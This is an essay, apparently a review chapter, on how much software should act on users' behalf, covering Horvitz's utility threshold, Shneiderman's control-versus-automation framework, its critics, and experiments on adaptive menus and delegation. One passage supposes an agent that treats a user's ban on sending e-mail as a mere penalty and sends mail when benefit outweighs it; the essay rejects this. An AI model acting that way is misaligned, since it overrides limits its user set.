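The user either has a given goal (G) or does not (¬G), and the program either acts (A) or does not (¬A). Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. The values in this table are illustrative and do not come from his paper.

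| | User wants the calendar (G) | User does not want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.1 |
| Program does not act (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

The program doesn't know which column it is in. It has only a probability p, based on the message, that the user wants the calendar. The expected utility of each choice is therefore an average of the two outcomes in its row, weighted by their probabilities:

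Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

If p is close to 0, the program should leave the user alone, and if p is close to 1, it should act. In between is a threshold, p*, at which the two choices are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives:

p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The left side is the benefit of wanted help multiplied by the chance that the user wants it. The right side is the harm of unwanted help multiplied by the chance that the user doesn't. Solving for p* gives:

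p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold p* is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted action. In the example, the harm is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the benefit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. The program should act only if the probability that the user wants the action is greater than 60%.

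The threshold depends on the circumstances. It is higher for people who are concentrating on something else, because they mind an unwanted calendar more. People in a hurry lose more when help doesn't come, so if u(¬A,G) falls from 0.4 to 0.1, p* drops to 0.50. Horvitz also mentions a large screen, where an unwanted window covers less of the user's work.

The program can also ask the user whether they want the calendar. Suppose a question is worth u(D,G) = 0.85 to a user who wants it, slightly less than getting it immediately, and u(D,¬G) = 0.8 to a user who doesn't, slightly less than not being interrupted. The same algebra gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the calendar. Asking is better than doing nothing above 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31, and acting is better than asking above 0.7 / 0.85, or about 0.82. At a probability of 0.5, doing nothing is worth 0.70, acting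 0.55 and asking 0.825, so the program should ask.

Now suppose the designer adds an undo button that removes an unwanted appointment in one click, raising u(A,¬G) from 0.1 to 0.7. If the program cannot ask the user first, p* falls from 0.60 to 0.33, so an override can justify more automation. If the program can ask, it should now do so only when p is between 0.31 and 0.40, and act without asking above that. Shneiderman had complained in 1997 that asking permission is itself an interruption, and a good undo button removes most of the need to ask.

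But if LookOut saved appointments silently, users would not know to press the undo button, and u(A,¬G) would stay near 0.1. Undo also doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as sending a letter.

### Whose utilities?

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly, but most people would probably have kept Microsoft's defaults. Keeping them is fairly harmless if the designer and the user want the same things.

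Suppose instead that a provider gains 0.3 every time its program acts, perhaps because a travel assistant earns a commission on each booking. Adding 0.3 to both outcomes in the top row of the table lowers the provider's threshold to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40, while the user's remains 0.60. At a probability of 0.5, the program books the trip, although the user's expected utility is 0.55 with the booking and 0.70 without it. The user can't tell this from the screen, because a program with a low threshold looks just like one that guesses badly. A user who could see and change the threshold, as in LookOut, could at least correct it.

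The same formula works without a user. A bank can let G stand for "this applicant will repay", fill in the table with its own profits and losses, and compute a threshold for approving loans. The applicant wants the loan whether or not they will repay it, but the calculation doesn't take that into account. Horvitz's framework reconciles automation with control when a program infers what its user wants, but it gives people no control when a company uses it to judge what they are like.

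Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of reasoning to agents built on large language models in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how much better it could do if it knew the answer to a question, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. In the example, at a probability of 0.5, the program's best choice without asking is worth 0.70. If it knew the answer, it would always make the right choice, worth 1, for a gain of 0.30. The trouble of answering averages 0.175, so the program should ask. Dong and colleagues find that this method does at least as well as thresholds tuned by hand.

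*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) proposes training a controller to predict the success, cost and risk of a critical error for each possible next step, including handing the problem to a person. It also argues mathematically that such a controller should be built with caution, because a single trial of each step can rank the steps wrongly.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to four choices: stay silent, ask, offer something the user can reject, or act. It also rejects treating a lack of permission as just another penalty in that comparison. If someone has told an agent never to send e-mail in their name, and the agent counts disobeying as a penalty of 5, it will send the e-mail whenever it expects a benefit of 6. A prohibition has to rule the action out before the agent compares any utilities. Maes's condition is best understood in the same way, because users don't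 really have a bypass if a designer removes it whenever automation looks valuable enough.

### The ten levels

Shneiderman's 2020 argument was aimed at an older habit of ranking automation along a single line. The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints a later wording of its ten levels, which are roughly these:

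1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
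9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Shneiderman calls this scale "mind-limiting" and admits repeating the idea in his own textbooks. He thinks it taught designers that more automation must mean less control, and he sees the same mistake in the car industry's six levels of self-driving. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took the levels.

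The scale also measures more than one thing. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer shows, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. LookOut has no fixed level, because it might do nothing about one message, ask about the next and act on a third. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens improved on the scale in 2000 by dividing a job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Shneiderman objects that this still treats full automation as the goal, but it lets a designer automate the analysis and leave the decision to a person, which is close to what he wants.

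### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman replaces the line with a square. One axis runs from low to high human control and the other from low to high automation. He illustrates the four quadrants with ways of giving pain relief to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed safety limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose |
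| Low human control | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses the doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

The fully automatic machine's sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The simple trigger uses what the patient knows but needs protection against overdoses, so the pump ignores further requests for six to ten minutes and limits the total dose over one to four hours. Shneiderman prefers the design in the upper right, which would also explain the limits to patients and have staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and study the records.

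His other main example is the phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture, chooses the moment and can edit the result. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen to refocus. This fixes the problem that spoiled the pictures of his 1997 debate while keeping autofocus.

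He doesn't think every product should combine high control with high automation. People play the piano or ride a bicycle because they enjoy doing it themselves, so high control and low automation suit pianos and bicycles. Mousetraps and land mines have little of either.

### Can both be high at once?

The pain pump is a less clear example than it looks. With the simple trigger, the patient controls the size, frequency and total of the doses within the limits. In Shneiderman's preferred design, software chooses the size, so the patient gives up that decision. And if the patient squeezes the trigger three minutes after the last dose, either pump withholds another, as it should.

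The patient may gain control over the result. A thermostat, another of Shneiderman's examples, shows this more clearly. People who set it to 20 degrees no longer decide when the heating comes on, and don't want to, but they have far more control over the temperature than people who feed a stove by hand. Automation increases control in such cases, provided that the person chooses the target and can see whether the machine is meeting it.

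Shneiderman's paper places some products in two quadrants. Automatic gearboxes and anti-lock brakes appear in the lower right, where the computer has control, and again among the examples in which both user control and automation are high. Each placement makes sense, depending on whether one considers control of the component or of the car. With anti-lock brakes, the driver does not control the separate pulses but can steer a car that would otherwise have skidded.

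Focusing a camera involves only one decision. The camera makes it nearly every time, but the user's choice takes effect whenever the two differ. If automation means how much of the work the machine does, and control means whose choice takes effect when they differ, then both automation and user control can be high for a single decision. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report on research needs, instead defines the level of automation as the control or authority that the AI has over a given task. Under that definition, the two cannot both be high for one task, since giving the camera final authority over focus takes it away from the user. Much of the disagreement over Shneiderman's claim comes from the difference between these two definitions of automation.

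In an interview published by The Next Web (2022), Shneiderman said that designers can highly automate some tasks while leaving people in control of creative tasks and matters of personal preference. This claim is more modest than the diagram suggests, and easier to defend. Designers still have the hard task of deciding what to automate and whether the user's choice or the machine's output takes precedence when the two conflict.

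The camera is a poor guide to automated decisions about users. A photographer chooses the subject and someone with a thermostat chooses the temperature, but in a ranked feed the company usually chooses the goal and the reader sees only the result. Shneiderman suggests that giving users more control over recommendations could make them more satisfied and limit manipulation, but he doesn't say what the controls would be.

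Without measures of user control and automation, it is hard to settle where a product belongs on the two axes. Shneiderman praises surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control. Angelique Taylor, reviewing his book *Human-Centered AI* in 2022 (*AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, Issues in Science and Technology), uses the da Vinci surgical robot as an example of high control with low automation. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) puts a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes, whereas Shneiderman had cited spell-checking as help that carefully preserves user control.

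Shneiderman's paper calls for objective measures of control and autonomy for particular tasks. Researchers could start by recording, for each kind of decision, how often the software acts without a request, how often users notice, and how long they take to reverse the action. The camera would do very well on these measures, but users might need months to reverse a credit score.

### Where the computer may act alone

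Shneiderman accepts full computer control when nobody has time to step in. His examples include airbags, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. In Horvitz's terms, asking the user is worthless if the answer would come too late. Because mistakes in such systems are so serious, Shneiderman wants them to be designed very carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use.

The weapons are a questionable example on this list, because elsewhere in the paper he counts the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, among the disasters caused by excessive autonomy. A person's lack of time to decide doesn't show that the machine will decide well.

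*Human-controllable AI* (2025), which uses Shneiderman's two axes, treats unsupervised high-speed trading as excessive autonomy because markets can become unstable before anyone reacts. An airbag has to act quickly because crashes happen quickly, but trading firms chose their speed, so they can hardly use it to justify doing without human control. Shneiderman adds that market managers can often use trading records to repair the damage afterwards, a kind of override that is impossible with an airbag.

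His clearest example of excessive automation is the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, relying on a single sensor. Boeing did not train pilots to override the software and left it out of the manual, a secrecy that was indefensible whatever one thinks of the automation. Taylor counts 346 deaths in the two crashes in which investigators suspect the software. The pilots had some time to act and tried to pull the nose up, but the software kept pushing it down and they didn't know why the nose kept dropping.

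Shneiderman also warns against excessive *human* control. A breath tester can stop a drunk driver from starting a car, and an interlock prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear senses the ground. Each device blocks a person's action, and letting people bypass it would defeat its purpose. The same is true of a fraud detector. But drivers know what the breath tester measures and can pass it by sobering up, while people flagged by a fraud detector often don't know what it found or how to change it. The exception for interlocks therefore does not automatically extend to fraud detectors.

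Lack of time does not justify excluding users from most decisions that concern them. A lender can wait a day for an applicant to correct an error. A ranked feed has to appear quickly, but its reader can choose the order in advance.

### Critics of the framework

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, see an inherent tension between giving people control and using automation that largely controls itself. They think Shneiderman resolves it by limiting the automation, which does not remove the underlying conflict. They cite Maes's car-repair example to argue that people also need good ways to delegate.

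Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's most practical objection is that the framework relies on people to supervise machines, which people do badly. They get bored, lose track of what is happening and forget how to do the job. When an automated car reaches its limits, the driver has a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and steer correctly. In *HFES's Book Review (2022)*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gives a friendly account of Shneiderman's book and also interprets the framework as a search for the most automation that still allows the most supervision, so Sadeghian and Hassenzahl are not misrepresenting it.

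The objection is strong for cars and for the control centre that monitors hundreds of pain pumps, but much weaker for cameras and thermostats, whose users give an instruction, see the result and don't have to stay alert for emergencies. Shneiderman had also acknowledged in 2020 that people lose skills and find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, but he called these difficult questions and did not answer them.

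Sadeghian and Hassenzahl doubt that explanations would help, since a machine that explained everything as it went along would overwhelm its user. They worry about "pseudo-accountability", in which people take the blame for a system they couldn't really follow. For example, an override that nobody could use in time protects the manufacturer more than the user. Shneiderman wants people to be responsible for what they do with computers, so pseudo-accountability should trouble him more than the charge that he limits automation.

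Their alternative is to treat autonomous machines as counterparts that people negotiate with as they do with colleagues, without making the machines look or behave like people. They imagine a typewriter that writes a book by itself. Its owner can edit the text, but editing is different from writing, and the owner may not feel responsible for the book. The idea describes the experience of using such a machine rather well, but they admit that most of it remains unexplored, and it doesn't settle whose decision should stand when the person and the machine disagree.

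Others accept human authority but reject Shneiderman's insistence that computers are tools and never teammates. Taylor objects that robots can physically do things that people can't, and hopes to apply his principles to them as well. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, allows AI to be both tool and collaborator as long as people keep leadership and final authority. Under that condition, the choice between "tool" and "teammate" matters less than either side supposes, because a teammate the user can always overrule is much like a very capable tool in practice.

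Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, has a better reason for thinking that the word "tool" matters. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) reports telling Shah that any computer is just a tool, or a "supertool". Shah replied that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency of their own. Shah still liked the word "supertool" and said he wished he had used it.

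### A typed request and a panel of controls

Interest in the 1997 debate has returned with the rise of chatbots. *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)* (Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu, 2025) announced a workshop in Italy on combining agents with direct manipulation. The organisers, including Lieberman, who built Letizia, argued that better algorithms alone would not fix language models' false statements, unpredictable output and lack of transparency, and that better mixed-initiative interfaces were also needed. The organisers of UIST, a conference on interface technology, scheduled Shneiderman and Maes to debate again in Detroit on 4 November 2026. The conference organisers wrote in their announcement that neither side had won, and that designers had come to accept automation as useful if people can understand it, control it and recover from its errors.

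Shneiderman presented a proposal for chatbots in March 2026 at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information, in a talk called "Supertools for Taking Control of Search". In *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*, Shah and White (2026) quote him describing generative AI as "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed".

In the proposal, the user first types a request in ordinary language. The program responds with a compact panel of buttons, menus, tick boxes and sliders that shows what else the user could specify. The user then revises the request, the settings or both, and further panels appear to suit the task. AI sets the defaults, adjusts them to the context and makes recommendations. Shneiderman took his examples from websites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels, where people already work this way.

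Someone who asks for a restaurant for Friday, for instance, might see a panel already set to two people, 7:30 p.m. and a two-mile radius. The agent has guessed all three settings, but the user can see them and change any of them with one click. This is direct manipulation applied to the agent's assumptions. It also avoids much of Horvitz's problem of whether to ask, since a visible default is a suggestion the user can ignore.

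Shneiderman argues that a blank prompt box requires people to remember what they could ask for, while a panel of options lets them recognise it. According to his note, ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about, so he designed an interface for it that displays a selection of goals, styles, tones and formats. He believes it would lead people to attempt more ambitious tasks but reports no test of this. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that is both useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt.

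In this proposal, Shneiderman concedes a good deal to Maes. The user now starts in natural language, which Shneiderman had dismissed in 1997, and AI infers the settings. He keeps the visible display of choices and the ability to reverse them.

The panel's main weakness is that many people will not change its settings. A booking site could set the default to the restaurants that pay it most, and a busy customer might well accept them. Visible defaults make such steering easier to detect but do not prevent it. The company also decides which settings to show. In an abstract published by CHIIR (2026), Shneiderman praises how Google Search and Netflix rank results. Ranking helps people find things, but it gives them control only if they can influence the order or turn ranking off. His proposal does not require companies to allow either.

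Ryen White, a Microsoft researcher who co-chaired the conference, wrote to Shneiderman afterwards about AI's growing ability to carry out long, complex tasks. A panel works well at the start of a task, when the user is looking at the screen. An agent that works for several hours will make choices that no panel listed in advance, often while the user is doing something else. It will need a rule for when to interrupt the user, which Shneiderman's proposal does not include.

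## Laboratory tests of interfaces that rearrange themselves

Shneiderman claimed in 1997 that surprising changes slow people down and put them off a system. Researchers had been testing versions of this claim since the mid-1980s, mostly with menus, which are easy to rearrange and time. Their results support the claim when items keep moving in a menu that people could otherwise learn, but not for adaptive interfaces in general. In several experiments, people worked faster with the adaptive version and liked it better.

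### A telephone directory and a reordered menu

The earliest of these experiments produced evidence against Shneiderman's position. In *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, Greenberg and Witten (1985) had people look up names in a large telephone directory through a series of menus. In the adaptive version, software tracked which names a person looked up and rebuilt the menus so that those names took fewer choices to reach. Witten, Greenberg and Cleary had described the method in *Personalizable Directories* (1983). People found names faster with the adaptive menus than with fixed ones, though Greenberg and Witten warned that their example was highly constrained.

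Four years later, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, got nearly the opposite result. Sixty-three people completed 24 tasks, 12 with a menu in a fixed order and 12 with a menu that kept moving the most frequently chosen items to the top. In the first set of tasks, people with the changing menu were significantly slower and made more errors. In the second set, the type of menu made no difference to performance. Even so, 81% preferred the fixed menu.

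The directory had more than a thousand entries, so hardly anyone could have memorised where a name was, and a good guess saved the user whole steps. Reordering a short menu, by contrast, saves only a little mouse movement and prevents people from learning where things are. *Comparing Static, Adaptable, and Adaptive Menus* (Findlater, 2004) adds that the directory needed only a simple and stable model of its user, which made the task especially suitable for adaptation.

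### Rearranging a menu once

Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, tested a gentler change that moved as many as four frequently used items to a section at the top of a menu and left the rest in their usual order. Seventeen people at the University of Maryland and NASA used their ordinary font menus for four weeks and split ones for the next five. Average selection times fell by 17% at NASA and by 27% to 58% at Maryland, depending on the program. Of the 13 people who gave an opinion, nine preferred the split menus and one preferred the old ones.

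They then ran an experiment with 36 frequent computer users, who each made 100 selections from each of nine 15-item menus. Some menus were alphabetical, some were split, and some listed all items in order of how often the task required them. The table shows the average time per selection, in seconds, over the last 25 selections.

| Position of the frequent items in the alphabetical menu | Alphabetical | Split | Ordered by frequency |
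|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Near the middle | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| Near the top | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.55 |

Split menus were significantly faster than alphabetical ones only when the frequently used items had been near the bottom of the alphabetical menu. Error rates did not differ significantly. People ranked split menus best and menus ordered by frequency of use worst, presumably because that order looks random to anyone who doesn't know the frequencies.

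Sears and Shneiderman explained the times by assuming that people move straight to items they know and read down the list for items they don't. This account fitted their data well, but simpler models fitted about as well. If the account is right, a menu that keeps changing is slow because people must search again for items they had already learned to find.

None of these split menus changed while people were using them. Shneiderman had therefore helped produce good evidence for rearranging a menu based on records of its use and then leaving it fixed.

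### Letting the user rearrange it

Findlater and McGrenere took the split menu and varied who controlled its top section. Twenty-seven students made 200 selections with each of three menus, then repeated the same 200. The static menu always showed the four items that the task would require most often. The adaptive menu reserved two places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones, and could change after every selection. The adaptable menu began with an empty top section, which students could fill during the break by clicking arrows. These are the results for the second round:

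| | Static | Adaptable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for 200 selections | 307 s | 319 s | 332 s |
| Average number of errors | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Students who liked it best | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Students who found it most frustrating | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the static one, as Shneiderman would have expected, but only by about an eighth of a second per selection. The comparison also favored the static menu, because the experimenters chose its four items knowing which selections users would have to make, whereas a real designer doesn't know in advance what each user will need. The adaptive menu started with the same four items, so most changes could only make it worse.

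The adaptable menu worked well only for people who customised it. Three students never did, and two more seem to have misunderstood how to. Four of these five used the adaptable menu first, so they may not have realised that a short list at the top would help. The 22 who customised it averaged 301 seconds, about the same as with the static menu. In a follow-up experiment with 30 people, Findlater tested whether earlier experience with other menus makes people more willing to customise, but found no significant effect.

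Customising also took an average of 142 seconds, which the table does not include. Those who customised saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need roughly 1,100 selections to make up that time. The experimenters had based the task on an office assistant's records, and the assistant would have taken five or six months to make that many selections from these menus. Compared with an ordinary menu with no top section, customising would make up the time after perhaps 350 selections. People who don't customise may have sensibly estimated that it would save them too little time.

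McGrenere, Baecker and Booth had already compared adaptive and adaptable menus in a long field study of Microsoft Word 2000. Word's menus hid commands that the user had not chosen for a while. Users could still open the full menu or turn the adaptation off, which met Maes's bypass condition, but they could not see what the software had recorded about them. The researchers also gave people a much sparser interface, to which they could add the commands they wanted. About 65% preferred this version and 15% preferred Word's adaptive menus. But the customizable version was also far simpler, and people may have liked it for that reason.

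### Copying instead of moving

In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) tested whether the trouble came from predicting which buttons users would need or from moving the buttons around. They built three adaptive versions of Word's toolbars. The first copied buttons the user was likely to need onto an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. The second moved buttons out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which pushed the neighbouring buttons aside. The third coloured likely buttons magenta.

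Twenty-six people used these versions and an unchanging one to complete flowcharts, sort quotations and edit posters. Their times hardly differed between versions, probably because they spent most of the time thinking about the task. In their final rankings they significantly preferred the version with copied buttons. They found the magenta buttons distracting and not very helpful.

To get more precise times, the researchers showed eight colleagues pictures of buttons and asked them to click each one as fast as possible. People were significantly faster with copied buttons than with no adaptation. The improvement with moved buttons fell just short of significance (p = 0.073), and the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) later reported that copying had proved faster than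 moving, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

There is still a good case for copying items to an extra toolbar, because people can ignore the copies. Findlater and Gajos call this *elective* adaptation, whereas *mandatory* adaptation moves an item from its usual place. Elective adaptation meets Maes's bypass condition, but people must glance at the extra toolbar to find out whether it holds what they need. Even when it did, the eight colleagues used the original button between 7% and 19% of the time.

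Gajos and colleagues also suggested why split menus succeeded in 1994 and failed in 2004. The earlier menus changed at most once per session, whereas the later ones could change after every click. This explanation fits the results, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and nobody had yet varied the rate of change on its own.

### How often the software must be right

Suppose that someone takes 1.5 seconds to choose a command from a familiar menu. An adaptive menu moves the command it expects to the top. If the guess is right, the choice takes 1.2 seconds. If it is wrong, the command has shifted and the person needs 2.1 seconds to find it. A right guess therefore saves 0.3 seconds and a wrong one wastes 0.6. The menu breaks even when the two balance:

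accuracy × 0.3 = (1 − accuracy) × 0.6

This gives a break-even accuracy of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 67%. The formula has the same form as Horvitz's threshold for acting, with seconds in place of utilities. At 50% accuracy the average choice takes 1.65 seconds, so the old menu is faster. At 80% accuracy the average falls to 1.38 seconds.

If the software copies the command instead of moving it, a wrong guess wastes only a glance, say 0.2 seconds. If a right guess saves 0.3 seconds, the break-even accuracy drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, so software that is right half the time becomes worth having.

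With long, unfamiliar lists, the software can be wrong far more often and still save time. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find countries in randomly ordered lists of 50, in which the software highlighted four or eight likely names. When it was right 60% of the time, people took 2.7 seconds to find a highlighted name. With plain highlighting, they took 8.7 seconds to find a name that the software had missed. The experiment did not include a list without highlighting, but if finding a name in one would have taken 8 seconds, a wrong guess adds 0.7 seconds and a right one saves 5.3, so highlighting saves time on average once it is right more than about 12% of the time.

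In the same experiment, wrong highlighting seemed to make people slower to use correct highlighting, an effect the formula leaves out. They found correctly highlighted names in 2.3 seconds when the highlighting was always right, compared with 2.7 seconds when it was right 60% of the time. Nine of the 12 also believed that the 60% version had failed more than half the time, perhaps because they remembered the long searches better than the quick successes.

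Tsandilas and schraefel also tested a version that shrank the names the software had not highlighted. People were slightly faster with it when all the software's guesses were right. When some were wrong, they made 105 errors with it, compared with 42 when the unhighlighted names stayed at full size.

### Accuracy and predictability

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that separated predictability from accuracy. Twenty-three people clicked on 60 buttons in each of four conditions, using either the normal menus or an extra toolbar with copies of eight buttons. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out. In the others, its contents changed at random, but the researchers made sure it contained the right button just as often. They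 expected predictability to affect satisfaction and use of the toolbar more than accuracy would.

| Toolbar | Time | Used when it held the right button | Frustration (1–7) | Feeling of control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, right 50% of the time | 196 s | 69% | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Random, right 70% of the time | 176 s | 89% | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, right 50% of the time | 199 s | 73% | 3.50 | 4.41 |
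| Predictable, right 70% of the time | 177 s | 84% | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy made people about 10% faster, while predictability made no significant difference to speed. People also found the random but more accurate toolbar less frustrating and more useful than the predictable but less accurate one. These results are the best evidence from the early experiments against Shneiderman's position. But the toolbar only held copies of menu commands, so people could ignore its unexpected changes and use the normal menus. Random changes to the menus themselves would probably have done much more harm.

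Predictability still mattered to people. Like accuracy, it significantly increased their feeling of control. The effect of accuracy is odd, because people had the same control in all four conditions. They could use the toolbar or ignore it, but could not change what it contained. People evidently feel more in control of software that gives them what they want, so surveys of how in control users feel may mostly measure how good the software's guesses are.

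High accuracy has a less obvious drawback. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments in which people using very accurate adaptive menus became less aware of the commands they were not using, and later did worse on new tasks. Maes had a similar worry about personalised news.

### Interfaces that AI adapts or generates

Software could generate whole interfaces long before language models could. Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock (2008) summarise six years of work on SUPPLE, a program that designs an interface to suit a person's device, tasks and abilities. In an evaluation with 17 participants, people with motor impairments were faster and more accurate with the interfaces SUPPLE made for them, and strongly preferred them. Able-bodied people were also faster, but they preferred the look of the original. SUPPLE adapted the interface only once, at the start, so people could learn the new layout.

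More recent systems adapt to what people say. In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a cinema-booking assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If a user asks for an IMAX cinema nearby, the assistant removes other cinemas from the screen and sorts the IMAX ones by distance. If the user's wishes conflict with the available options, it proposes going back to an earlier step. Thirty-three people used both this assistant and a simpler one that gave advice as text in the chat. With MAESTRO, their final bookings left fewer of their firm requirements unmet, and they made fewer choices along the way that went against their stated preferences. They did not finish significantly faster or succeed significantly more often.

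MAESTRO helped people choose better but saved no time. This differs from the 1989 pattern, in which adaptive menus meant to save time sometimes wasted it. MAESTRO's changes were also easier to understand, because they followed from something the user had just said. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from rearranging the screen, since MAESTRO also had a different layout and gave advice about going back.

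A wrong guess could be more serious here than in a menu, because users who can't find a command know it must be somewhere but may never learn that a cinema was left out. MAESTRO reduces this risk by treating a preference as binding only if the user says something like "must" or "only".

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, used AI to give people more controls by turning phrases in their written requests into sliders, menus and switches. Someone who asks for a funny blog post, for example, gets a slider for how funny it should be, and can see which words in the result the slider affected. Twelve people came closer to a target text with these controls than by typing alone, and found the program easier to control and understand. Since the user moves the sliders, this is an adaptable interface, and the result is consistent with the students'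 preference in 2004. But Zhang and colleagues compared the sliders with typing, not with software that adjusts the tone automatically.

Alves, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making*, asked 12 people about mock-ups of software that records where users click and uses the records to improve a screen's layout. Most wanted a preview of the new layout, which they could accept and then adjust. Findlater and McGrenere had suggested a similar compromise in 2004, in which software occasionally proposes changes to a menu. The 12 participants were judging mock-ups, though, and people who like the idea of approving changes may tire of doing it repeatedly.

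### Short sessions, set tasks and helpful software

Most of these experiments lasted between one and two hours. Mitchell and Shneiderman's participants were no longer slower by their second set of tasks, so a short session can exaggerate how much a change slows people down. It can also understate the disruption, because moving a menu can affect people more when they have used it for years. Findlater and Gajos recommend letting participants become experts before testing them, which few of these experimenters did. The study of font menus at Maryland and NASA, which lasted nine weeks, was an exception.

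The tasks were also artificial for a good reason. When Gajos and colleagues gave people realistic work in 2006, variation in thinking time hid the differences between the toolbars. To get clear results, they had to tell people which button to press. But people who are told which button to press cannot change their minds, discover a better command or be steered to a worse one.

The software in these experiments was meant only to help the participants. They and the experimenters agreed on what counted as a right guess by the software, and a wrong one delayed the participant by a few seconds. A shop could use the same methods to put its most profitable product at the top of a menu. If many customers then chose that product because it was at the top, the shop's records would show an accurate prediction.

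People may be slow to suspect this. In the 2008 experiment, many participants noticed that the random toolbar behaved randomly but often assumed it was trying to "guess" or "help".

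## Experiments on choosing, delegating and overriding

The menu experiments gave people no decision to delegate. In other experiments, psychologists and economists have asked people whether they would rather choose for themselves or leave the choice to a program. These experiments test Shneiderman's premise that most users want to be in control. But people who want control don't always use it, and using it doesn't always help them. For example, someone might insist on having a setting and then never open it, or change it and make things worse.

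### Paying to keep a choice

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) measured how much money people would give up to make a choice themselves. Fifty people completed the experiment at University College London. They began with 120 rounds of picking one of two coloured shapes. In half of the rounds, picking the right shape won £10, and in the other half, picking the wrong shape lost £10. The experimenters told them to look for any rules, but there were none, and everyone was right half the time.

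In another 120 rounds, people could let a program choose for them. The screen showed the program's accuracy and fee, which both changed from round to round. A person guessing alone could expect £5 in a winning round, so it paid to delegate whenever the program's expected winnings, minus its fee, were more than £5. The experimenters made this true half the time.

People delegated in only about 29% of rounds. In the winning rounds, they kept the choice for themselves 47% of the time when delegating would have paid. They delegated 5% of the time when keeping the choice would have paid. On average, the program had to be worth £8.15 before they were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves. A free program that was right 80% of the time would have been worth £8, just below that threshold.

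Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the extra £3.15 a *control premium*. Overconfidence explains some of it, since people believed they picked the right shape 57% of the time. Allowing for that belief reduces the premium to £2.50 when people stood to win and £3.53 when they stood to lose.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think participants knew what keeping control cost them, because their estimates of how often they had delegated wisely were right on average. But people can know roughly how well they did without having decided to give up money for control, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

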